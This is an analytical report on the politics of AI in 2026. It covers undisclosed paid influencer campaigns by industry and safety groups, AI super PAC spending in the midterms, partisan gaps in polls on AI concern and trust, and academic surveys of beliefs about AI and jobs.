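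Other things matter besides length. Trazzi pointed to a YouTube video in which the channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their elected representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. By his account, another video promoting the same email tool had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails. He thought the first video succeeded because it was entirely about sending the email. Some of its viewers may already have been worried about AI and needed only an easy way to say so. One donor pointed out that Trazzi's own clips had no call to action.

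Views, minutes and emails don't show whether a clip gives people a worse understanding of the speaker than the full interview would. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch one or the other, then asking both groups what the speaker believes, how sure he is and what would change his mind.

### Influencers paid to promote the industry

In spring 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to talk about the threat from China's progress in AI. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation of AI. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. WIRED first reported the offer after the agency approached its reporter, Taylor Lorenz, and The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI,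 Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprinted long extracts from WIRED's story.

The sample script began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The speaker would then say that China might get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. The campaign had written in advance what would sound like a parent's spontaneous worry. The script is also a warning about AI, but the danger in it comes from a foreign country winning the race. A viewer who accepts this view has a reason to oppose slowing American companies down.

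Two mothers with large followings posted videos in favour of building AI in America. Both labelled the posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor, so their followers could not tell that the money came from people with a stake in AI regulation.

The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against big technology companies, and its headline overstates the evidence. OpenAI said it had no organisational tie to Leading the Future and had given it no company money, according to Huxiu. Leading the Future's donors and early backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a co-founder of Palantir, who are free to spend their own money. That is a close connection, but it is different from a company funding the campaign.

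A $5,000 video would need 1.25 million views to match the $4 per 1,000 views in Trazzi's best case. Build American AI was evidently willing to pay for something besides views, most likely followers' trust in someone they have watched for years.

The largest investigation of such payments so far is Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. The articles defended chip sales to China, attacked "AI doomers", or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Only three took a cautious view of AI.

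Few of the posts showed any sign of payment, so Model Republic inferred payment from their links. A shortened link in a post usually sent the reader through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before opening the article. That address included a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links opened pages whose web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is a marketing company that WIRED reported on in 2022, and one creator who confirmed working for it had used links that passed through the same tracking address.

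Under an archived copy of Urban Legend's terms, creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links also invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. The terms and the invitation are strong evidence of a paid arrangement, but they don't prove that every influencer was paid for every post, since a link that nobody clicked might have earned nothing.

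The evidence about who paid Urban Legend is weaker. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't show that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Model Republic is a campaigning publication. Its site directs readers to the accounts of The Midas Project, which campaigns against the conduct of AI companies. Model Republic therefore had more reason to look for paid posts on the industry's side than elsewhere. But it published its data, so others can follow the links and check the conclusion.

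Some of the articles also appear to have been paid for. Trending Politics, a conservative site, had filed four of the five pieces in these campaigns as sponsored. A reader could find a paid article through a paid post and think an influencer and a journalist had independently reached the same view. Hiding the common sponsor makes the message more persuasive than it should be.

### Money behind the warnings

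Groups that warn about AI risk also pay for attention, and some have found that they get little otherwise. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow, which drew 1.8 million. Its presenter, Hank Green, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Creators can therefore take a sponsor's money without adopting its opinions, though viewers of the episode might not have guessed that Green had doubts.

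By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Separately, a fellowship in Berkeley trained experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their content in that time to be about AI's effects on society. In June the Center for AI Safety advertised for someone to recruit creators and clippers who would continually share its material. Huxiu quotes the advertisement's phrase for this, "build the amplifier network".

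The institute's largest known effort is an advertising campaign. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the campaign could cost up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In North Carolina, the institute is spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements (Cardinal & Pine, 2026).

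One advertisement praises the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care" and argues that a machine cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. The announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Neither mentions extinction, although the institute describes its mission as steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". The advertisements do reflect real demands, since the campaign asks for rules to protect children and jobs. But someone who supports the campaign because of them may not know that its sponsor is also worried about human extinction.

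Huxiu found that a public relations firm ran a page recruiting builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for the campaign, regardless of how many followers they had. Recruits would follow a common framework and be paid 10 to 15 working days after posting. Both the recruitment and Build American AI's script relied on the idea that viewers trust ordinary people more than lobbyists.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular science videos, described an offer of paid promotion in a video on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu's account of the video, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a large fee to say that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had already written a script that specified which papers to cite and how much fear to show, and it allowed few changes. She refused. She added that people were also paying for optimistic messages about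 AI, and that most such deals are never disclosed.

Her account is first-hand evidence that somebody made such an offer, but it isn't enough to trace the money. The client could have been a safety group, a company or someone else with a reason to spread alarm. Her claim about most deals goes well beyond her own experience.

On the available evidence, the industry's side has concealed its sponsorship more often than safety groups have. Model Republic's case rests on a large set of links that anyone can examine, while Hossenfelder's case is about one offer, which she turned down. The Future of Life Institute also announced its campaign under its own name. However, the two groups that publicised the industry's payments both campaign against the industry, and an equally determined search might find more hidden payments by safety groups.

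### Campaign advertisements that leave out AI

Both sides also spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an article for Bellingcat, an organisation that investigates using public records. She compared the advertisements in Google's public archive with the funders' filings to the Federal Election Commission.

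Leading the Future ultimately paid for an advertisement telling voters in Utah that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and for another telling voters in Texas that Chris Gober, a Republican, was a "MAGA warrior". It had received $125 million from Brockman and his wife, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It had passed $20 million each to Think Big, a super PAC that appeals to Democrats, and American Mission, which appeals to Republicans.

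Its main opponent, Public First Action, did the same. Public First Action wants stricter safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. It funds one super PAC for Democratic candidates, Jobs and Democracy, and another for Republicans, Defending Our Values. In Texas, Jobs and Democracy promoted the Democrat Colin Allred and Defending Our Values the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, taking opposite attitudes to Trump.

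None of these four advertisements mentioned AI, and Koltai found that many others didn't either, so viewers could take no cue about AI from them. The advertisements could still increase affective polarisation, since they encouraged Democrats to see MAGA as an enemy and Republicans to admire a fighter. Each network needs the winners to be grateful, not voters to agree with it about AI, and backing both parties gives it allies whichever one wins.

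The chain of organisations makes the money hard to trace. Public First Action is a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be used on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a donation that pays for a group's other work frees money for advertising.

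The other network has drawn similar complaints. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a complaint made in May by the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, against Think Big and American Mission. The group alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies, both registered on the same day and based at mail centres. If so, the public could not see who made the advertisements.

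### What the midterm results suggest

Democrats won control of Congress, and groups that favour faster AI development "struggled to turn spending into victories", according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Chow attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres. AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had opposed the industry in the election and had AI money of its own.

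The most detailed figures combine AI with cryptocurrency, whose super PACs were the model for the AI ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

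Most of the $103 million in White's count probably came from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Even 5% of the $250 million that both industries spent together would be only $12.5 million. AI groups may have spent more in the last few days, but only a very large increase would change this conclusion.

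The AI networks had concentrated on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores in a New York Democratic primary. Sledge argues that they then retreated because they realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". AI's unpopularity would also explain why so many advertisements didn't mention it, but campaigns usually talk about whatever polls best, and other topics may simply have polled better.

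The super PACs can still claim a high success rate, because many of the candidates they supported were certain to win. Suppose a group backs 90 candidates in safe seats and ten in close races, and seven of the ten lose. It can announce that 93% of its candidates won, although it lost most of the races where its money could have mattered. White (2026) makes this criticism of the crypto and AI industries in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She found that they had gone undefeated only in races "they were always going to win".

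The advertisements may still have helped the candidates who lost the close races. A group may spend most where its candidate is in trouble, so heavy spending and defeat can go together even when the spending helps. Many candidates also lost because it was a good year for Democrats. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The results show that tens of millions of dollars could not rescue candidates in a bad year. They are much weaker evidence about what voters think of AI regulation, since many of the advertisements never told voters that it was at stake.

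## Party differences in concern about AI

Polls consistently find that Americans in both parties worry about AI. Democrats worry more than Republicans, by 1 to 24 percentage points depending on the poll.

### Pew's yearly question, 2021 to 2025

The non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked people every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew recruits respondents by randomly sampling home addresses. It groups independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters.

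In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. The Republican figure had fallen by 9 points since 2023, which implies it was about 59% then, while the Democratic figure had risen from 46%. The gap of about 13 points closed mostly because Republicans had grown less worried.

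In 2021, only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure for all adults was 37%, which suggests that Republicans were in the low or mid 40s. Concern therefore probably rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2021 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged.

The national figures barely changed while the parties were moving in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* puts the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited at 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The national figure for June 2026 was 52%, but Pew analysed that survey by age, so its analysis doesn't show whether the parties have stayed level with each other.

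A survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison supports Pew's result for 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked 2,519 people in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Respondents first read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, music recommendations, medical research and military programmes. One of the two most worried answers was chosen by 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans supported federal funding for AI research (54% compared with 45%).

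### Wider gaps in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans about AI in the spring and summer of 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full results of both surveys. Two more polls followed in September, after Coxon's resignation had put human extinction in the headlines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* covers a poll for The Economist. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers one by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

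| Poll | Question and the answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, 9–15 June 2025, 5,023 adults | "Increased use" of AI in daily life: "more concerned than excited" | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, 7–16 October 2025, 2,519 adults | "How risky" AI will be for society: top two of five answers | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults | Impact of AI on the US "over the next 10 years": somewhat or very negative | 45% | 38% | 7 |
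| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | The same question and answers | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026, US adults | AI's risks: "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI development in the US: "too fast" | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Only the two Annenberg surveys in the table asked the same question, and the gap between the parties shrank slightly from the first to the second. The gap appears to widen rapidly down the table as a whole, but the questions change along with the dates, so the widening may not reflect a change in opinion.

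Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac put the combined 73% in its headline, but it could equally have reported the 38%, which would have made the public sound much calmer.

Quinnipiac also found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed and the rest gave no opinion. That total is high enough to limit how much the parties can disagree about the standards. If Republicans made up a third of the respondents and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, 58% of Republicans would still have supported them. A total of 73% is too low to set a useful limit, so the parties could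 still differ a great deal in how much they fear for human survival.

### How the question changes the gap

The best evidence that wording matters comes from Annenberg's spring survey. The same 1,330 people answered several questions in the same weeks, so neither the date nor the choice of respondents can explain why the gap between the parties varied. The parties were 7 points apart on whether AI's effect on the country would be negative, 18 points apart on whether they opposed new data centres nearby, and 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap reached 65 points when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump.

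The gap also depends on which harm a pollster mentions. In the summer survey, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on six areas of life over the next ten years. The table shows the party gap on each area and on the country as a whole. The first column counts only "very negative" answers, and the second adds "somewhat negative" ones. Democrats were more pessimistic in every case.

| Effect of AI on | Gap on "very negative" | Gap on both negative answers |
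|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 3 | 5 |
| Children's safety online | 11 | 9 |
| Privacy and data security | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 11 | 12 |
| Education and skills | 8 | 13 |
| Jobs | 11 | 16 |
| The environment | 18 | 21 |

The two parties differ most on AI's effect on the environment, a subject they disagreed about long before AI became a polling topic. Some of the Democrats who expect AI to damage the environment are probably applying their existing views about heavy industry. In the spring survey, the gap was 15 points on the economy and 14 on household energy and utility bills, but only 6 on mental health. A poll focused on power stations and pollution will therefore make AI look like a more partisan issue than one focused on children or loneliness.

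Answers to the AP-NORC question about speed probably depend on more than concern about AI. A person can think AI is dangerous and still say its pace is about right because they believe slowing down would help China. Trump has made that argument against a slowdown. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China a highly important aim for AI policy and to stress economic growth. Part of the 22-point gap may therefore reflect differences in what people would sacrifice for safety rather than in how worried they are.

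Pew's question could have the opposite fault of hiding a real difference. Respondents weigh concern against excitement, so someone who is slightly uneasy gives the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe. If most worried Republicans were slightly uneasy and most worried Democrats were badly frightened, Pew would still have found the parties level, while YouGov's "very serious" answer would show the difference. Both polls could therefore be accurate, even if nobody's opinion changed between June 2025 and September 2026.

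### Counting only the strongest answer

Annenberg's question about data centres shows how much a poll's findings can depend on which answers the pollster adds together. Respondents could say they would strongly or somewhat support new data centres in their area, strongly or somewhat oppose them, or neither support nor oppose them.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly oppose** | | | |
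| February–March 2026 | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| June–July 2026 | 54% | 36% | 18 |
| **Strongly or somewhat oppose** | | | |
| February–March 2026 | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

A journalist who counted only strong opposition could write that the parties had moved 5 points further apart since the spring, while one who counted both answers could write, from the same responses to the same question, that they had moved 3 points closer together.

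The two measures give different results because opposition grew differently in each party. Among Democrats, strong opposition rose by 17 points while mild opposition fell by 3. Many Democrats who were mildly opposed in the spring seem to have become strongly opposed. Among Republicans, strong opposition rose by 12 points and mild opposition by 3, while support fell from 28% to 19%. More of the Republican change seems to have come from people who had not been opposed before.

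Neither headline would be reliable, because the samples are too small to measure such changes. Based on Annenberg's precision figures, the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way on a single party gap and roughly 10 points on a change in the gap. The second margin is somewhat smaller in practice, because 1,241 people answered both surveys and tended to give similar answers each time. Even so, changes of 5 and 3 points could easily be due to chance.

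In Annenberg's summer survey, counting only the strongest answer, rather than all negative answers, narrowed the party gap on five of the seven subjects in the earlier table. The exceptions were privacy and children's safety, along with data centres. On all three, more than half of Republicans had already given a negative answer, so the parties differed mainly in how strongly they felt. This pattern makes sense where worry is widespread in both parties, but it rests on small differences in one survey.

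YouGov's question may be another such case if general concern about AI's risks is as widespread as Quinnipiac's figures suggest. The 29% of Republicans who called the risks very serious do not include those who chose a milder answer, so the figure does not mean that the other 71% think AI is safe.

### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as that party's supporters. YouGov reports independents separately, and 45% of them called AI's risks very serious, which puts them between the two parties. Leaving independents who lean towards a party out of that party's figures would make the gap look wider.

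As a rough calculation, suppose that a quarter of the people Pew would count as Democrats, and a quarter of those it would count as Republicans, are independents who lean towards that party, and that they answer like YouGov's average independent. Including them would lower YouGov's Democratic figure from 53% to 51% and raise its Republican figure from 29% to 33%, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 18. The gap would probably narrow less in practice, because leaners are likely to think more like the party they lean towards. Different definitions of party can explain some of the difference between YouGov and Pew, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

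Figures for independents also need care because the group is small once people who lean toward a party are excluded. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, published in the spring, reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little about AI. The center's August results from the same survey gave 61%, based on only 162 people. The August figure included people who named no party, which may explain the difference.

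### Which party holds the White House

Answers to some questions about AI partly reflect views of the president. When Annenberg asked in the summer of 2026 whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, about 58% of Republicans said it had, compared with 80% of Democrats. Republicans who said so were criticising an administration of their own party.

A question about what people want in future conflicts less with party loyalty. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI in October, a gap of 13 points. Navigator is a progressive polling project and may prefer questions that show support for regulation. Its survey also came three months after Annenberg's, so the difference between Annenberg's 22-point gap and Navigator's 13-point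 gap may have other causes. But both polls found that majorities in both parties wanted stronger rules.

The change of president could also help explain Pew's yearly results. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was in office, and their worry had declined by the first summer of Trump's second term. Democrats may have become less willing to trust AI once Trump was promoting it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the rise in Democratic concern, from 31% to 46%, happened by 2023, when Biden was still president.

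The timing of the polls may also have affected the party gap. YouGov and AP-NORC both polled in the second half of September 2026, soon after Trump had said that he had no concerns about AI. If Republicans were adopting his view, the gap should have widened at about that time. Both polls are consistent with this, but neither included an earlier reading of the same question, so they can't show whether Republicans had been more worried in August.

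Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% of Americans expected more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. Two weeks of alarming headlines had evidently not greatly changed people's expectations. But the total can stay steady while the two parties move in opposite directions, as happened in Pew's figures between 2023 and 2025.

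### Trust in the government to regulate

Republicans and Democrats have differed less in how much they worry about AI than in who they think should deal with it. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how confident they were that the government could regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop it responsibly. Pew had asked the same questions in 2024, when Biden was president.

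| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Less confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | Republicans, by 16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | Democrats, by 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | Republicans, by 1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | Democrats, by 12 |

Republicans gained confidence in the government while Democrats lost it, reversing the parties' positions with a combined swing of 29 points. The figure for all adults rose only from 62% to 67%. This is the clearest sign in any of the polls that opinions about AI policy follow party loyalty, since it is hard to think of another reason for the reversal.

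Loyalty to Trump made Republicans less sceptical than before, but 61% still had little or no confidence in a government that their own party ran.

A March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults helps to rule out another explanation, that Democrats had lost faith in regulation. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. However, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans, so most Democrats still believed that a government could regulate AI. Large majorities of both parties, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats, distrusted China to regulate it.

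### Trump, Harris and the two parties

In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of Americans approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 67% disapproved. Even without separate figures for each party, the total shows that his own supporters are not united behind him on AI. Republicans and people who lean towards them made up about two in five of Annenberg's respondents. If the proportion in the AP-NORC poll was similar, more than a fifth of this group did not approve, even if no one outside it approved.

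Annenberg's question about Harris produced a far larger party gap than any question about AI itself. In the spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was still the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

AI stood out because more people saw no difference between Harris and Trump. In each party, 22% said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. Annenberg suggests this may be because the subject is new and the parties have no established positions on it. If so, the gap between the parties could grow once they take clearer positions. The survey ended in March, six months before the leading politicians of both parties began arguing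 about extinction and a pause.

However, the 65-point figure is a poor measure of how divided people are about AI. Respondents could not observe how Harris would have governed, so they had to rely on their general opinion of her and Trump, and many would probably have given the same answer about an unrelated issue such as fisheries policy. Comparing AI with the other issues is more informative because party loyalty affects all eight answers. The comparison shows that party loyalty affected answers about AI slightly less than usual.

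Voters are far less certain which party they trust on AI. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on the issue, the only good news for them in that survey. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had "a significant advantage".

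The AP-NORC poll suggests why such results can conflict. At the end of that month, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans, but 39% trusted neither. A pollster who doesn't offer "neither" as an answer pushes many of those people to pick a side. If 22 of the 39 points went to the Republicans and 17 to the Democrats, a 2-point Democratic lead would become a 3-point Republican lead. A party's small lead on AI may therefore depend more on how a pollster treats people who trust neither party than on what the party has said or done.

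### Opinions of AI companies

The parties have also come to see the companies differently. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also become relatively more popular with Republicans.

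These results closely match Pew's. Over the same two years, the party gap in confidence in AI companies also grew from 1 point to 12. The exact match is a coincidence, because one survey measured reputation scores and the other counted sceptical people. But two organisations found a similar change using different methods, so the change is probably real.

The Washington Times overstated the result when it said Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of companies such as OpenAI. The 12-point gap between the parties shows that Democrats think less of OpenAI than Republicans do, not that nearly all Democrats dislike it. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, not far below the 44% of Republicans who said so.

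Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026 Trump had responded to its dispute with the Pentagon by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute may have lowered Anthropic's standing with Republicans and raised it with Democrats, cancelling out the advantage that other AI companies have among Republicans. But Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026, so there is no earlier score to check this against. Many respondents may also have known little about the company. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 6% of adults used its chatbot, Claude, and 44% used ChatGPT.

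### Whether the parties are moving apart

Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions since 2024 in their trust in both the government and AI companies. The trend is based on only two Pew surveys, but both used the same questions and large samples, and the changes are too big to be explained by chance.

Polls show a clear trend in concern about AI itself only up to 2025, and the parties moved closer together over that period. The 2026 results are scattered. Annenberg's two surveys show no widening between spring and summer, as the gap went from 7 points to 5 on AI's overall effect and from 24 to 22 on whether the government had done too little. The margin of error is about 10 points, however, so a moderate change in either direction is possible. YouGov and AP-NORC found much larger gaps, but neither has earlier published party results here for the same questions. Pew's 1-point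 gap can't serve as a baseline for YouGov's 24-point gap because the two polls asked different questions.

In 2023 Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2026 Democrats were more worried in every poll that compared the two, whatever the wording, and several pollsters are unlikely to have made the same mistake in the same direction. Democrats are therefore very likely the more worried party now, but it is not yet clear whether the difference is closer to 5 points or 20, or whether it grew in September.

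The sharpest change in any of these surveys was in opposition to local data centres, which rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in the four months between Annenberg's surveys. Republicans ended the period almost as opposed as Democrats had been at the start. The gap between the parties changed little, but most supporters of both parties now objected.

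## Divisions other than party: jobs, trust and country

One Republican may worry about AI because she expects it to take her job, and another because he distrusts the companies that make it. Party averages don't show this difference, so several academic surveys have grouped people by what they expect AI to do or by whom they trust.

### Four sets of beliefs about work

In a November 2023 survey, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether it would help workers or replace them. Public Opinion Quarterly published the resulting paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, in 2026 under a slightly longer title.

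The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who give similar combinations of answers. The software tries different group sizes and patterns of answers until it finds those that best reproduce the survey, so nobody decides beforehand who belongs to which group.

Suppose a survey asks whether AI will replace workers, lower wages and reduce hiring. The software finds two equally large groups. In the pessimistic group 80% of people answer yes to each question, and in the optimistic group 20% do. One respondent answers yes, yes and no. The chance of that combination is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, for a pessimist and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, for an optimist. This respondent therefore has an 80% chance of being a pessimist. The groups are a summary of the answers. Researchers choose how many to keep and what to call them, and it isn't always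 clear which group a person belongs to.

Borwein and her colleagues identified four groups. "Complementers" think AI will improve workers' skills, create jobs and raise wages, and they tend to favour retraining, education and social insurance. "Substituters" think it will replace workers and make the economy worse, and they are more likely to want automation taxes, immigration restrictions and heavy regulation of AI. "Uncertains" do not know what to expect. Descriptions of the fourth group, "Skeptics", differ. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes them as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, whereas the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a summary of her next project, describes them as lacking decisive views. People who have considered and rejected AI's promises would probably respond to a warning differently from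 people with no firm view.

Borwein and colleagues write in their abstract that "a significant portion of the public" sees AI as a threat. The phrase could mean a fifth or a half, so it is a poor basis for claims about how many voters a party could win by opposing AI.

According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro says complementers lean liberal and substituters lean conservative. The article also reports that people in every party ranked retraining as the best response to job losses. The team's own figures contradict this, in a Foreign Affairs essay that Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Coming AI Backlash*. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans gave immigration restrictions an average of 4.0 and retraining only about 3.5. Retraining did come first among respondents as a whole, with an average of about 4.

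### Existing division or potential division

The survey supports the abstract's claim that beliefs about AI were "already aligned with political preferences" in 2023. The abstract also says that politicians could easily exploit these differences in future, which is a prediction.

The headline of *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) puts the battle in the future, but the article describes attitudes as "becoming polarized along standard partisan lines" and suggests that voters adopt their leaders' views. A single survey cannot show that attitudes are changing. It also cannot show whether voters followed politicians, or whether people who already wanted less immigration were more ready to believe that workers were under threat.

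The link with party has probably changed since Borwein and colleagues did their survey in 2023. Republicans were then more worried about AI than Democrats, which fits a conservative lean among substituters. By the summer of 2026, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm jobs, so substituters may now lean towards the Democrats or neither party. Magistro calls public attitudes "very malleable" and plans to survey 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months. Until she has done so, the 2023 results are a poor guide to which party would gain from a backlash.

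### Politicians, citizens and the value of work

Politicians and the people they represent also disagree about what AI will do to jobs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often expected AI to complement workers and favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and to want protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the makeup of the two groups. Citizens who fear for their jobs may therefore feel that no party is listening to them.

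For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India why they value their jobs. About a quarter cared mainly about pay and benefits. The rest cared more about purpose, companionship or status, and these motives were spread evenly across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers. One worker in five said they would not quit even for a guaranteed income worth 120% of their salary.

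Workers who cared mainly about pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects. But expecting AI to harm jobs in their own industry went with a steeper increase in political pessimism, and in the feeling that the system is "rigged", among the other groups. A politician who promises displaced workers money may therefore misjudge what many of them are angry about. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which also supported the survey. His evidence on quitting comes from a hypothetical offer, and people might choose differently if the offer were real.

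### Trust

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to measure support for slowing AI development and for banning the most advanced forms of AI, such as systems smarter than people.

The table shows how many standard deviations support changed when a person's trust was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. Each effect compares people who were alike in the other two kinds of trust.

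| More trust in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| The government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |

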